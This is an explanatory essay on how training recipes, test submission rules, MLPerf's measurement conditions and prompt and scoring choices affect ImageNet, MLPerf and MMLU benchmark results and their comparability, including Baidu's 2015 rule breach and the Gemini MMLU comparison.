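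A fairly simple remedy is to pick a resizing method at random for each step of training. A network trained this way scored between 75.8% and 76.4% with all six methods the researchers tested.

### A 2015 network with a 2021 recipe

Training makes a bigger difference than any single step in the table for ResNet-50. A training *recipe* covers how long the network trains, how quickly it adjusts its weights, how the software distorts the photographs for variety, and much else. Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, write accuracy as a function of three things:

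accuracy = f(A, T, N)

A is the architecture, T the training recipe and N the measurement noise. They kept A fixed by using an unmodified ResNet-50 with the usual 224-pixel test images, and looked for a better T. The table compares three of their results with earlier ones.

| Recipe | Passes through the training photographs | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2015 | 90 | 75.3 |
| PyTorch | 90 | 76.1 |
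| DeiT, designed for a transformer | 300 | 78.4 |
| New short recipe (A3) | 100 | 78.1 |
| New medium recipe (A2) | 300 | 79.8 |
| New long recipe (A1) | 600 | 80.4 |

The longest recipe took 110 hours on four graphics processors and added 5.1 points to the original result. Extra training time explains only part of the improvement, since the short recipe made just ten more passes through the photographs than the original, at a smaller size, and still gained 2.8 points. The new recipes also changed the training method. All three, for example, blend pairs of photographs and train the network to recognise what is in both.

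Luck is not a plausible explanation either. Wightman and colleagues trained the network 100 times with the medium recipe, changing only the random seed. The results ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, with a standard deviation of 0.10 points.

### Architecture comparisons that did not hold up

A paper that introduces a new architecture usually trains it with an up-to-date recipe. According to Wightman and colleagues, most such papers compare its results with those from older publications. The older recipes may have been weaker, so a difference in scores can't be attributed to the architecture alone.

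To see how much this matters, they also trained other networks with the long recipe: SE-ResNet-50 and ResNet-50-D, which are modified versions of ResNet-50; EfficientNet-B1, which handles about as many pictures per second as ResNet-50; and ViT-B, a large transformer.

| Network | Earlier result (%) | Long 2021 recipe (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 80.4 |
| SE-ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| ResNet-50-D | 79.3 | 80.7 |
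| EfficientNet-B1 | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| ViT-B | 81.8 | 80.4 |

In the earlier results, all four other models beat ResNet-50, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. With the new recipe, only ResNet-50-D does, by 0.3 points. But the researchers designed the recipe for ResNet-50 and did not adjust it for the other models, so the last column favours ResNet-50. That column is good evidence that the old gaps were unreliable, but not that ResNet-50 is the better design.

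They also ran a fairer test. They worked hard on separate training recipes for ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size. Both recipes used 300 passes through the training photographs and the same batch size (the number of photographs processed at a time). Then they trained each network with both recipes.

| | Recipe for ResNet-50 | Recipe for DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.2% |
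| DeiT-S | 79.6% | 80.4% |

These results give the complete table that the two invented papers lacked, and they show the ranking reversing, with each network winning under its own recipe. ResNet-50's lead of 0.3 points is shaky, since its average over the 100 training runs was only 79.7%. It is safer to conclude that the gap between the two architectures ranges from almost nothing to 1.2 points, depending on the recipe.

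Training every architecture with the same recipe is therefore not enough. Ideally, researchers would find the best recipe for each architecture and compare the results, but Wightman and colleagues consider this unrealistic because it would take too much time and computing power.

Two other well-known comparisons had the same problem. Liao and colleagues report that in 2018, a set of training and design tweaks added four points to ResNet-50 and lifted it above SE-ResNeXt-50, a newer network. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021) showed ResNets outperforming EfficientNets at every size. Its ResNets had changes to their dimensions and picture size as well as their training, so the training recipe does not account for the whole gain.

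EfficientNets can also improve. In a follow-up to *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy*, Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) raised the smallest EfficientNet from the 77.1% first published to 79.3% by using newer training methods and correcting the mismatch in object size between training and testing. Comparing a retrained ResNet with the original EfficientNet results would repeat the old mistake, this time in ResNet's favor.

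### Baidu's 200 submissions

All the choices so far were within the contest's rules, but in 2015 a team at Baidu broke one. Its *Deep Image* paper reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, ahead of Google's 4.82% and Microsoft's 4.94%, and better than the 5.1% measured for a human.

According to the organisers' statement on the ImageNet website (2015), the team used at least 30 accounts to send at least 200 sets of guesses to the test server between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. The limit was two a week, or about 48 over that period. The team sent more than 40 in one five-day stretch in March.

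The organisers saw two ways a team could gain from this. It can submit many versions of nearly the same system and report whichever happens to do best. It can also use the test results to decide what to work on next, which turns the test photographs into a development set.

A rough calculation suggests how large the first advantage could be. With 100,000 photographs and an error of 4.58%, the standard error is about 0.07 percentage points. If 200 equally good systems made their mistakes independently, the best score would beat the average by about 0.18 points through luck alone, which is most of Baidu's 0.24-point lead over Google. Versions of one system make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain from picking the best was probably smaller. The calculation does not cover the second advantage.

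The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's, and asked it not to use the server or enter the contest for 12 months. The news site AIwire (2015) called this a ban. The team apologised for what it described as a mistake and added a note to its paper.

Because the limit was publicly defined and the server kept records, the organisers could show that the team had broken it and say which results were affected. They had no such basis for objecting to an entry that averaged six networks, even though averaging lowered Baidu's error by 0.82 points, several times its lead.

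The limit protected only the secret test labels, however. The 50,000 validation photographs came with their labels, and anyone could use them as often as they liked. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) used them as the test set for most of its experiments. Most other papers did the same, according to *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Recht, Roelofs and colleagues. After years of this reuse, the leading networks might have been good only at those photographs.

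### New photographs, nearly the same ranking

Recht and colleagues made a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs. They followed the original process as closely as they could, taking pictures from the same website and a similar period and giving online workers the same instructions. Then they tested a wide range of systems, from a method that predates modern neural networks to the best systems of 2018.

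Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the order hardly changed. The top network dropped to third place and the fourth rose to first, with the same rounded score of 72.2%. Those in 21st, 64th and 65th place stayed exactly where they were. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, networks that scored 70% and 80% on the old photographs would score 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones. The newest networks lost slightly less than older ones, though they should have lost the most if researchers had merely tuned their networks to the old photographs. Recht and colleagues think the new photographs were a little harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate photographs, the networks scored almost the same as on the old ones.

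*ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024), from Moritz Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, introduced a dataset made as unlike ImageNet as possible, but with the same scale and number of categories. Its pictures were chosen from the web by their captions alone, with no human checking. When key architectures were trained from scratch on these pictures, they ranked in exactly the same order as on ImageNet, and their relative improvements over their predecessors were similar. The scores themselves are much less stable. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt found that networks trained on ImageNet do significantly worse on another set of pictures chosen by caption.

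This is strong evidence that the rankings do not depend on one set of photographs, but much weaker evidence about whether they depend on training recipes. Recht and colleagues used published code and, where possible, networks that others had already trained. Each network's results therefore still reflected its original recipe, and a network that led because of better training would keep that lead on new photographs. Training from scratch, as in ImageNot, also does not by itself separate the effect of the architecture from that of the recipe if each architecture keeps the recipe it had before.

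The training recipe affected the gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S more than the choice of photographs did. Wightman and colleagues also tested both networks on the new photographs from 2019, and DeiT-S led with both recipes, by 0.2 and 1.3 points. Switching recipes changed the gap by 1.5 points on the old photographs and 1.1 on the new ones, while switching photographs changed it by only 0.5 points with one recipe and 0.1 with the other.

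This problem does not cast doubt on the overall progress. AlexNet, which won in 2012, scores 56.5% on the validation photographs, and the best network in the 2019 study scores 82.9%. A recipe effect of about five points is too small to explain that 26-point gap, but large enough to explain many of the gaps of one to three points on which papers based their claims for a new architecture.

### ImageNet in 2025 and 2026

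The contest is over, but researchers still use its photographs. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026), for example, uses them in its large-scale experiments. The textbook's claim about objectively comparable architectures also dates from 2026, five years after *ResNet strikes back*.

Wightman and colleagues helped by publishing their settings and trained networks in timm, an open-source library. Anyone can now compare a new design with a well-trained ResNet-50 instead of the 2015 figure, but nobody is required to.

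Documentation is also voluntary. In *Eval Factsheets* (December 2025), Bordes, Ross and colleagues at Meta proposed a standard form for describing AI evaluations, with ImageNet as one of the worked examples. They write that evaluation methods still lack documentation standards like those now common for datasets and models. The form's 27 questions, some mandatory and some optional, cover matters such as who made the test, where the data came from and how the scoring works. The form describes the benchmark but not how each network tested on it was trained, so anyone comparing two ImageNet scores still has to look in the papers or their code for the training recipe, the picture size and the number of crops.

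## From 2018: MLPerf fixes the model and measures the system

In the ImageNet contest, the result was accuracy, and each team used whatever computer it liked. MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware and software that began in 2018, requires every entrant to run the same neural network on the same data and reach the same accuracy, and the result is how fast they do it. ResNet-50, a subject in the ImageNet comparisons, is now part of the evaluation condition, and the subject is the chips and software, which were the support system in the ImageNet contest.

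A group of companies and universities created MLPerf, and the industry consortium MLCommons now runs it. One suite covers *training*, in which a network learns from data, and another covers *inference*, in which a trained network answers queries. An earlier contest, DAWNBench, also timed how long training took to reach a set accuracy, but it let teams change the network and the training method. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) says this made it hard to compare hardware fairly.

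### Which ResNet-50, and how accurate

Mattson and colleagues count at least five variants of the network called "ResNet-50", and the differences between them had made older claims about training speed hard to compare. MLPerf chose version 1.5 and specified how to set its starting weights and distort the training photographs.

Entrants choose between two divisions, *closed* and *open*, and only closed results are meant for direct comparison. In the closed division, entrants may rewrite the code to suit their own chips, but the network and the training procedure must be mathematically equivalent to MLPerf's reference version. In the open division they may change both, as long as they keep the data and the measure of quality. The split is a little like SPEC's base and peak scores, except that SPEC's testers may never change the program.

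The clock starts when the system first touches the data and stops when the network reaches a *quality target*. For ResNet-50, the target was 74.9% top-1 accuracy in the first round and 75.9% in the second, just below what PyTorch's standard recipe reaches. Without a target, entrants could trade accuracy for speed. Less precise arithmetic, for example, can speed up every training step but make the finished network less accurate, and the lost accuracy may only show up late in the run.

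MLPerf could not fix every training setting, because the best settings depend on the size of the system. A cluster with many chips needs large batches of photographs to use them all, but large batches make learning less efficient. In the first round, ResNet-50 needed about 64 passes through the photographs with batches of about 4,000, but could need more than 80 with batches of about 16,000, or roughly 30% more computation. The rules therefore list the settings, or *hyperparameters*, that entrants may change. AMD, a chip maker, lists three for a recent language-model test: batch size, learning rate and the length of the warm-up phase.

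A rich company could still gain by searching longer for good hyperparameters. To limit this advantage, MLPerf allows *borrowing*, which lets an entrant copy a competitor's hyperparameters after the first results are in and run the test again, changing nothing else. Several entrants improved their results this way in the first two rounds, sometimes with hyperparameters from a different type of chip.

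Training time also varies by chance. Under the original rules, entrants ran each image test five times and every other test ten times. MLPerf then dropped the fastest and slowest runs and averaged the rest. MLCommons' *MLPerf Training* page estimates the remaining variation at very roughly ±2.5% for image tests and ±5% for others, so a 3% lead on a language-model test may be due to chance. If a run needs fewer passes through the data than the reference version with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts the run's time to match the expected number of passes.

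### How the load generator measures inference

*MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (Reddi, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) separates what the entrant builds from what MLPerf supplies. The entrant builds the *system under test*, which Dell Technologies' *Running the MLPerf Inference v1.1 Benchmark on Dell EMC Systems* describes as a defined set of hardware and software resources. MLPerf supplies the data, a program that checks accuracy, and the *load generator*, a program that sends queries to the system and times the answers. Because the load generator runs outside the system, it times the whole system and cannot isolate the chip's performance.

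The load generator can send queries in four patterns, or *scenarios*. The table shows how they worked for ResNet-50 in the first version.

| Scenario | How photographs arrive | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stream | One at a time, each after the last answer | Time within which 90% of answers come back |
| Multistream | A group of N every 50 milliseconds | Largest N the system can keep up with |
| Server | One at a time, at random moments | Most queries per second with 99% of answers inside 15 milliseconds |
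| Offline | At least 24,576 all at once | Photographs per second |

The scenario matters because chips work most efficiently on large batches, and a server that must answer within 15 milliseconds can't wait for a batch to fill. According to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*, in April 2026 a system with 288 NVIDIA graphics processing units (GPUs) ran the language model DeepSeek-R1 at 2,494,310 tokens per second offline and 1,555,110 in the server scenario, 38% fewer.

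A short test could miss the occasional slow answer, so the rules set a minimum number of queries:

queries = z² × p(1 − p) ÷ m²

Here p is the share of answers that must arrive in time, m is the margin of error, set at (1 − p)/20, and z is about 2.576 for 99% confidence. For p = 0.99 the formula gives 262,742 queries, which MLPerf rounds up to 270,336, and for p = 0.90 it gives 23,886.

Inference has a quality target too. The reference ResNet-50 scores 76.46% with 32-bit numbers, and an entrant's version must score at least 99% of that, which is 75.70%. Entrants may use less precise numbers, down to 4-bit integers, but in the closed division they may not retrain the network to recover lost accuracy. The target is easy to meet with 8-bit integers, which hardly affected ResNet-50 in the image-processing experiments of 2023.

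The rules also forbid storing answers for reuse and any trick that exploits the known test data or the fixed pattern of queries. The measured time excludes preparing the photographs, because a camera with its own chip and a website that receives JPEG files do this so differently that no single method would be fair to both.

### Competitors check the results

Entrants submit their code, their logs and a description of the system, including its processors, memory and software versions. Under MLPerf's submission rules, every entrant must review at least one other entry. An objection must cite the offending lines of code and the rule they break. If the review committee can't reach "grudging consensus", each organisation that entered has one vote, even on its own results, and a random number generator can break a tie as a last resort.

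This gives the job of checking entries to people with the expertise and motive to find a rival's mistakes. ImageNet's organisers, by contrast, saw only a file of predictions. The committee may waive a problem that changes performance by less than 2%, on the understanding that the entrant will fix it next time.

Each result also carries an availability label. *Available* systems are on sale or for rent, and at least one outside customer must already have received or rented one. *Preview* systems must qualify as available by about the next round and perform at least as well, or MLCommons marks the preview result invalid. The third category covers research, development and internal systems.

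MLCommons also uses its trademark to regulate how companies advertise MLPerf results. Its *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require a company that compares two results to state any difference in version, division, category, scenario or number of chips, and forbid comparing an MLPerf result with a figure from outside MLPerf.

### DeepSeek-V3 in November 2026

The training suite has since dropped ResNet-50. One of its current tests uses DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. MLPerf added that test in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA стала лидером во всех тестах MLPerf Training 6.0* (2026). The table shows three results from the closed division. Vera Rubin is NVIDIA's newest generation of chips, and GB300 belongs to the previous one. The last column is the number of GPUs multiplied by the time.

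| Round | GPU | Number of GPUs | Minutes | GPU-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | GB300 | 8,192 | 2.02 | 16,548 |
| November 2026 | GB300 | 1,024 | 8.03 | 8,223 |
| November 2026 | Vera Rubin | 1,024 | 4.14 | 4,239 |

With 1,024 GPUs each, the Vera Rubin system was almost twice as fast as the GB300 system. But NVIDIA (2026) reports that the fastest time in the November round came from 10,240 of the older GB300s. Ranking the chips by time alone would therefore put the older one first.

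The number of chips is the most obvious condition that MLPerf leaves open, and it has a large effect on speed. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that going from 256 to 1,024 Vera Rubin GPUs cut the time from 16 minutes to about four, a nearly fourfold speedup from four times the chips. Larger systems gain less. The June system had eight times as many GB300s as the smaller November one but was only four times as fast, though it also ran older software.

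Dividing by the number of chips does not produce a single ranking figure either, because the gap depends on the model being trained. NVIDIA reports a per-GPU advantage for Vera Rubin of 1.4 to 2 times across the seven tests of the November round. The new systems also have faster links between chips.

Submitters can also choose the numerical precision. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* page reports that the company's best time for training the language model Llama 3.1 405B improved 2.7-fold between two rounds in 2025. The company had doubled the number of GPUs and switched to NVFP4, a 4-bit number format. Doubling the GPUs can explain a factor of about two at most, which leaves a factor of at least 1.35 for the new format and any other changes. The network still had to reach the same quality target, so the gain in speed is real, but it comes from the chip and the training software together.

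### The same chips, 2.7 times faster

Software can change a score by more than a new generation of chips does. NVIDIA entered its GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, in the inference rounds of September 2025 and April 2026, which Wccftech's *NVIDIA Is Among the First to Submit MLPerf Inference v6.0 Benchmarks* compares. The later result on DeepSeek-R1 was 2.7 times higher through software alone, according to Smith's *Nvidia Claims MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with 288-GPU Blackwell Ultra Systems*. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that a 72-GPU system with the newer Vera Rubin chips beat the GB300 by 95% in September 2026.

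So a buyer who compared one company's chip from the 2025 round with another's from the April round could mistake half a year of software work for a better chip. HardverFokusz.hu also reports that NVIDIA's software had brought a further gain of up to 1.6-fold by September.

Rule changes, as well as better software, can improve results between rounds. Between the first two training rounds, six months apart, the best results for 16-chip systems improved 1.3-fold on average on the same hardware, even though MLPerf had raised several quality targets. Mattson and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to rule changes, which allowed a training method better suited to large batches.

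A score also depends on how much engineering a company can afford to put into faster software. This seems to matter far more for the chip maker than for the companies that build servers around its chips. Nine of AMD's partners entered the April inference round, and their results came within 4% of AMD's own, according to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*. A young company with a good chip and a small software team may therefore score well below what its hardware could do, and readers could not tell from the results whether the chip or the software was responsible.

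As with SPEC CPU, the results are useful to someone buying a whole system but are a much weaker guide to the chips alone. In the September inference round, 512 AMD GPUs placed first on DeepSeek-R1, ahead of NVIDIA systems with 288. That lead does not show which chip is faster, because the AMD result used 78% more chips. The best evidence on chips comes from pairs of results that share the same entrant, round, test and scale, like the two 1,024-GPU results.

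All closed MLPerf entries for a given benchmark train the same model and need only reach a set accuracy, so the results do not rank models. A fast time on DeepSeek-V3, for example, is no evidence that DeepSeek-V3 is a good model.

### Expense, gaps in the field and slow updates

Full training runs take a lot of computing time. *AIBench Training* (2020), which introduced a rival suite, reported that one pass through MLPerf's seven training tests took more than 355 hours, even with the Go-playing test stopped at 34%, short of its 40% target. Five repeats would have taken over 74 days. Entrants need large clusters to finish much sooner. Only members of MLCommons and its test partners may submit results for review.

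Companies can also choose which tests to enter, so many comparisons that buyers would like don't exist. Kim, in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, notes that Google did not enter its current chip in April 2026, AMD had no results for DeepSeek-R1, and only NVIDIA's platform had results for every model. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* called the results only partially comparable because the chip makers had picked different configurations, models and scenarios. Some of these gaps have closed. AMD submitted results for DeepSeek-R1 in September, and Google (2026) published training results for its Ironwood chips in November.

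Even so, 80% of the closed entries in the November training round ran on NVIDIA hardware. That may weaken the review by competitors. The rules count a parent company and its subsidiaries as one voter, but they count a chip maker and the customers who build systems from its chips separately.

MLPerf adds new tests slowly. Under its rules, work on a test starts about seven months before the deadline, and each working group adds at most two per round. ResNet-50, a network from 2015, remained the most popular inference test until April 2025, when, as AIwire reported, entrants submitted more results for the language model Llama 2 70B. Replacing tests faster would keep the suite closer to what people run but leave fewer rounds for comparing old results with new ones. The 2.7-fold gain on DeepSeek-R1 could be measured only because both rounds included the test.

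## From 2020: language-model scores depend on the prompt and the scoring code

MLPerf specifies the network, the data and the target accuracy for every closed entry, but the best-known tests of language models specify little more than the questions and the correct answers. Laboratories therefore have to decide how to present each question to the model and how to score its output, and they have made different choices.

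Much of this freedom dates from 2020, when OpenAI tested its GPT-3 model by writing each task out as text for the model to continue, instead of retraining it for every test. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces many later methods to OpenAI's paper, which described most of its procedures but did not come with code. Several popular tests are older than this approach, so their creators never said how to use them with it.

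MMLU, which also appeared in 2020, does have official code. The test has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including elementary mathematics, US history and law. For several years nearly every developer quoted an MMLU score, but many of those scores were not comparable, despite the official code.

### How one question becomes a mark

A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A *zero-shot* prompt contains only the question. A *few-shot* prompt puts solved examples before the question, usually five for MMLU, to show the model what kind of answer to give.

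Suppose the question is "Why does the Moon have phases?" and the correct answer is B. The table's probabilities and token counts are invented. The log probability is the natural logarithm of the probability in the column before it. A value closer to zero means a more likely answer.

| Answer | Probability of the letter | Tokens in the full answer | Probability of the full answer | Log probability | Log probability per token |
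|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Earth's shadow | 0.20 | 3 | 0.01 | −4.6 | −1.5 |
| B. We see changing amounts of its sunlit half | 0.30 | 9 | 0.00026 | −8.3 | −0.92 |
| C. Clouds | 0.05 | 1 | 0.001 | −6.9 | −6.9 |
| D. The Moon's rotation | 0.05 | 4 | 0.0005 | −7.6 | −1.9 |

One way to mark the question is to compare the probabilities of the answer letters. The prompt lists all four answers and ends with "Answer:", and the scoring code looks up how likely each letter is to come next. B, the correct answer, has the highest probability, 0.30, so the model gets the point.

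The code can instead compare the full answers, in what researchers call the *cloze* format. The prompt leaves out the list of answers. The code puts each answer after "Answer:" and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token multiplies the result by a number below 1, so long answers tend to score lower. "Earth's shadow" gets a probability of 0.01 and the correct answer gets 0.00026, so the model gets no point.

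The code can also let the model write a reply and then search that reply for a letter. In the example, the four letters have a total probability of 0.60, and the word "The" has the remaining 0.40. A model that always writes its most probable token will start with "The". Strict code that accepts only a letter at the start will mark this reply wrong. If the reply continues "The answer is B", more lenient code will find the letter and mark it right.

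### Correcting for length

Most scoring code that compares full answers is designed to keep short ones from having an unfair advantage. The table shows four ways to score an answer *a* to a question *q*.

| Correction | Score |
|---|---|
| None | ln P(*a* given *q*) |
| Tokens | ln P(*a* given *q*) ÷ number of tokens in *a* |
| Characters | ln P(*a* given *q*) ÷ number of characters in *a* |
| Likelihood without the question | ln P(*a* given *q*) − ln P(*a* given only "Answer:") |

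Dividing by the number of tokens gives the correct answer about the Moon the higher score, −0.92 against −1.5 for "Earth's shadow". But models split text into tokens differently, and EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* points out that two models can therefore get different scores even if they give every text the same probability. EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab, therefore divides by the length in bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. The last formula measures how much the question raises an answer's probability, which helps correct answers with unusual wording. OpenAI used this formula for three of GPT-3's tests and divided by the number of tokens for most of the others, giving no reason except that it improved the results.

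No correction is best for every test. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, compared all four on 15 models and ten tests. For all 15 models, dividing by characters gave the highest score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and the last formula gave the highest score on OpenBookQA, a science test. On BoolQ, where the only answers are "yes" and "no", dividing by characters slightly helped some models by accident, because "yes" is one letter longer than "no".

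Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, found that dividing by length often overcorrects and favours long answers instead. The paper proposes a formula with an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be. This formula showed less length bias across several tests and needs no extra runs of the model.

### Three MMLU scores for the same LLaMA model

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that LLaMA, a family of models from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face, the company that ran the leaderboard, investigated in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, which compares three programs that gave models the same MMLU questions with five examples: the test creators' original code, Stanford's HELM, and EleutherAI's code, which the leaderboard used. The table shows the percentage of correct answers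 for five of the eight models. The number in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Original code | HELM | EleutherAI's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed slightly. EleutherAI's, for instance, added the word "Choices" and left out an opening line that named the subject. The scoring differed more. The original code compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM checked whether the model's most probable next token was the right letter, and EleutherAI's code compared the probabilities of whole answers, each with its letter in front.

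The original code and HELM gave scores within 2.4 points of each other for all eight models. HELM can mark a model down for starting its reply with something other than an answer letter, so the five examples were apparently enough to get these models to reply with a letter. LLaMA-65B scored 14.8 points lower with EleutherAI's code than with the original, but GPT-NeoX-20B scored 7.1 points higher, so no single correction could convert one set of scores into the other. Switching to EleutherAI's code also moved Falcon-40B from third place to first.

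Comparing whole answers may not explain all of LLaMA's drop in score. In *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*, a post on the leaderboard's discussion page, a user blamed a fault in how EleutherAI's code handled tokens and estimated that a newer version of the code would raise LLaMA models' scores by about five points on average. Hugging Face did not measure the two effects separately.

Volunteers changed EleutherAI's code to match the original, and Hugging Face began testing all the models again. Until then, a laboratory that had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly could have measured 48.8%, compared it with the published figure of about 64%, and concluded that its training had gone wrong.

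### Weak models can know the answer but not the letter

GPT-NeoX-20B scored higher with EleutherAI's code because it had not learned to answer with letters. With the other two programs, it scored roughly 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, Biderman and colleagues measured 26.5% when the model had to choose a letter and 72.4% with the cloze format. They point out that if letters had been the standard in 2020, researchers might have decided that the model's training data was worthless.

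Models learn to use the letter format during training. Gu and colleagues tested one model, OLMo-7B-0424, on MMLU as it trained. Its letter scores were no better than guessing until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores were already rising before then. Later the letter scores overtook the cloze scores, which levelled off.

The cloze format greatly understates what strong models know. On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, Llama3-70B scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with the cloze format. The format can also hide differences between models. Hugging Face's leaderboard, which used the cloze format for this test, put Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B almost level, at 59.4% and 60.2%. Meta used letters and reported 67.6% and 78.6%. Both sources gave the models 25 examples, so both results could accurately be called "25-shot ARC-Challenge".

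Both formats are defensible. Choosing a letter is closer to how people take such tests, but the score then reflects knowledge of both the subject and the format. For a small model early in training, the score can depend mostly on knowledge of the format.

### How Gemini reached 90%

Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023. Pichai and Hassabis (2023), in *Introducing Gemini*, reported that the largest, Gemini Ultra, scored 90.0% on MMLU and was the first model to beat human experts, whose score the test's creators had estimated at 89.8%. On its Gemini web page, Google put the 90.0% next to 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4 and noted in a footnote that the earlier models' results came from different prompting techniques.

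GPT-4's figure came from an ordinary five-shot prompt. For Gemini's figure, Google had the model write out its reasoning and an answer 32 times for each question. If enough answers agreed, the code took the most common one. Otherwise it used the model's most likely answer without any reasoning. Google chose the required level of agreement using a separate set of questions.

Voting can make a model more accurate. Suppose a model gets a question right in half of its attempts and splits the rest evenly among the three wrong answers. If the attempts are independent, the most common of 32 answers is right about 98% of the time. But when a wrong answer is the most likely one, voting makes the model wrong more often, which is a reason to ignore the vote when the attempts disagree.

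The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), by Google's Gemini Team, includes results for both models under matching methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-shot prompt | 83.7 | 86.4 | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Most likely answer, no reasoning | 84.0 | 84.2 | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote of 32 attempts | 85.0 | About 87.3 | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Vote of 32, ignored when the attempts disagree | 90.04 | 87.29 | Gemini by 2.8 |

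Gemini outscored GPT-4 only with the method that Google had introduced, which added about six points to Gemini's score and three to GPT-4's. Without it, GPT-4 scored higher. The claim that Gemini beat human experts also depends on this method.

The five-shot comparison is also not perfectly fair, because GPT-4's 86.4% is OpenAI's published figure and OpenAI may have used a different prompt. Google measured both models for the second row, where they are practically tied. The safest reading is that GPT-4 was level or slightly ahead when the models answered without reasoning, and that Gemini gained more from the elaborate method.

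Google disclosed all of this, and someone who planned to run Gemini with 32 attempts per question could reasonably rely on the 90% score. Most readers of the announcement saw only two numbers side by side. Mai and Liang (2024), in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, wrote that this "was not a controlled comparison".

### What happened when Stanford re-ran the tests

Mai and Liang, who work on HELM at Stanford, ran MMLU on 25 models with the same five examples per subject and, as far as possible, the same prompts. Many of their results were close to the scores the developers had reported, but some differed by up to five points.

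| Model | Developer's score (%) | HELM score (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 86.8 | 84.6 | −2.2 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 82.4 | −4.0 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | 81.2 | 78.6 | −2.6 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 79.5 | 79.3 | −0.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 78.5 | 73.5 | −5.0 |
| Mixtral (8x22B) | 77.6 | 77.8 | +0.2 |

Some pairs of models reversed order between the two sets of scores. Claude 2.1 led Mixtral by 0.9 points in the developers' figures but trailed it by 4.3 in HELM's. With more than 14,000 questions, the standard error of a score near 78% is only about 0.35 points, so chance in the selection of questions cannot explain this 5.2-point swing.

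All eight models that outsiders could use only through a company's servers scored lower in HELM than their developers had reported, by 1.4 to 5.0 points. Of the 17 models with downloadable weights, 13 scored slightly higher than reported. Developers of the closed models may have chosen prompts that raised their models' scores, knowing that outsiders would struggle to check. Biderman and colleagues describe strong commercial pressure to do so and write that evaluations also serve as advertisements.

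But the common prompt may also have been a poor fit for some of the closed models. Anthropic's servers rejected prompts for Claude 2 that did not follow the company's format, so Mai and Liang had to change them. Claude 3 replied in full sentences, like the model in the Moon example, until they told it to answer with a single letter. A shared prompt stops developers from gaining an advantage by choosing their own, but it can still favour models that happen to handle it well.

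Many companies, including Anthropic, did not let outside users see token probabilities, so the only scoring method that worked for every model was to have the model write the letter of its chosen answer.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

Even two prompts with the same words can produce very different scores. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as spaces, line breaks, capitalization, the punctuation after a label, or whether a list used letters or Roman numerals. They allowed only formats a person might plausibly write.

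The researchers used 53 tasks in which the model had to choose from a fixed set of answers. For each task they picked ten formats at random, kept the solved examples and their order the same, and measured the gap between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. In a separate experiment on small changes, deleting the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy on one task from 4.3% to 82.6%.

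The gap between the best and worst scores tends to widen as researchers try more formats. Format also affected larger models and a commercial chatbot model. With 320 formats, the median gap was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and the largest gaps were 87.6 and 56.2. These figures don't show which model is more sensitive, because the researchers ran LLaMA-2-70B at reduced numerical precision and marked the two models by different methods.

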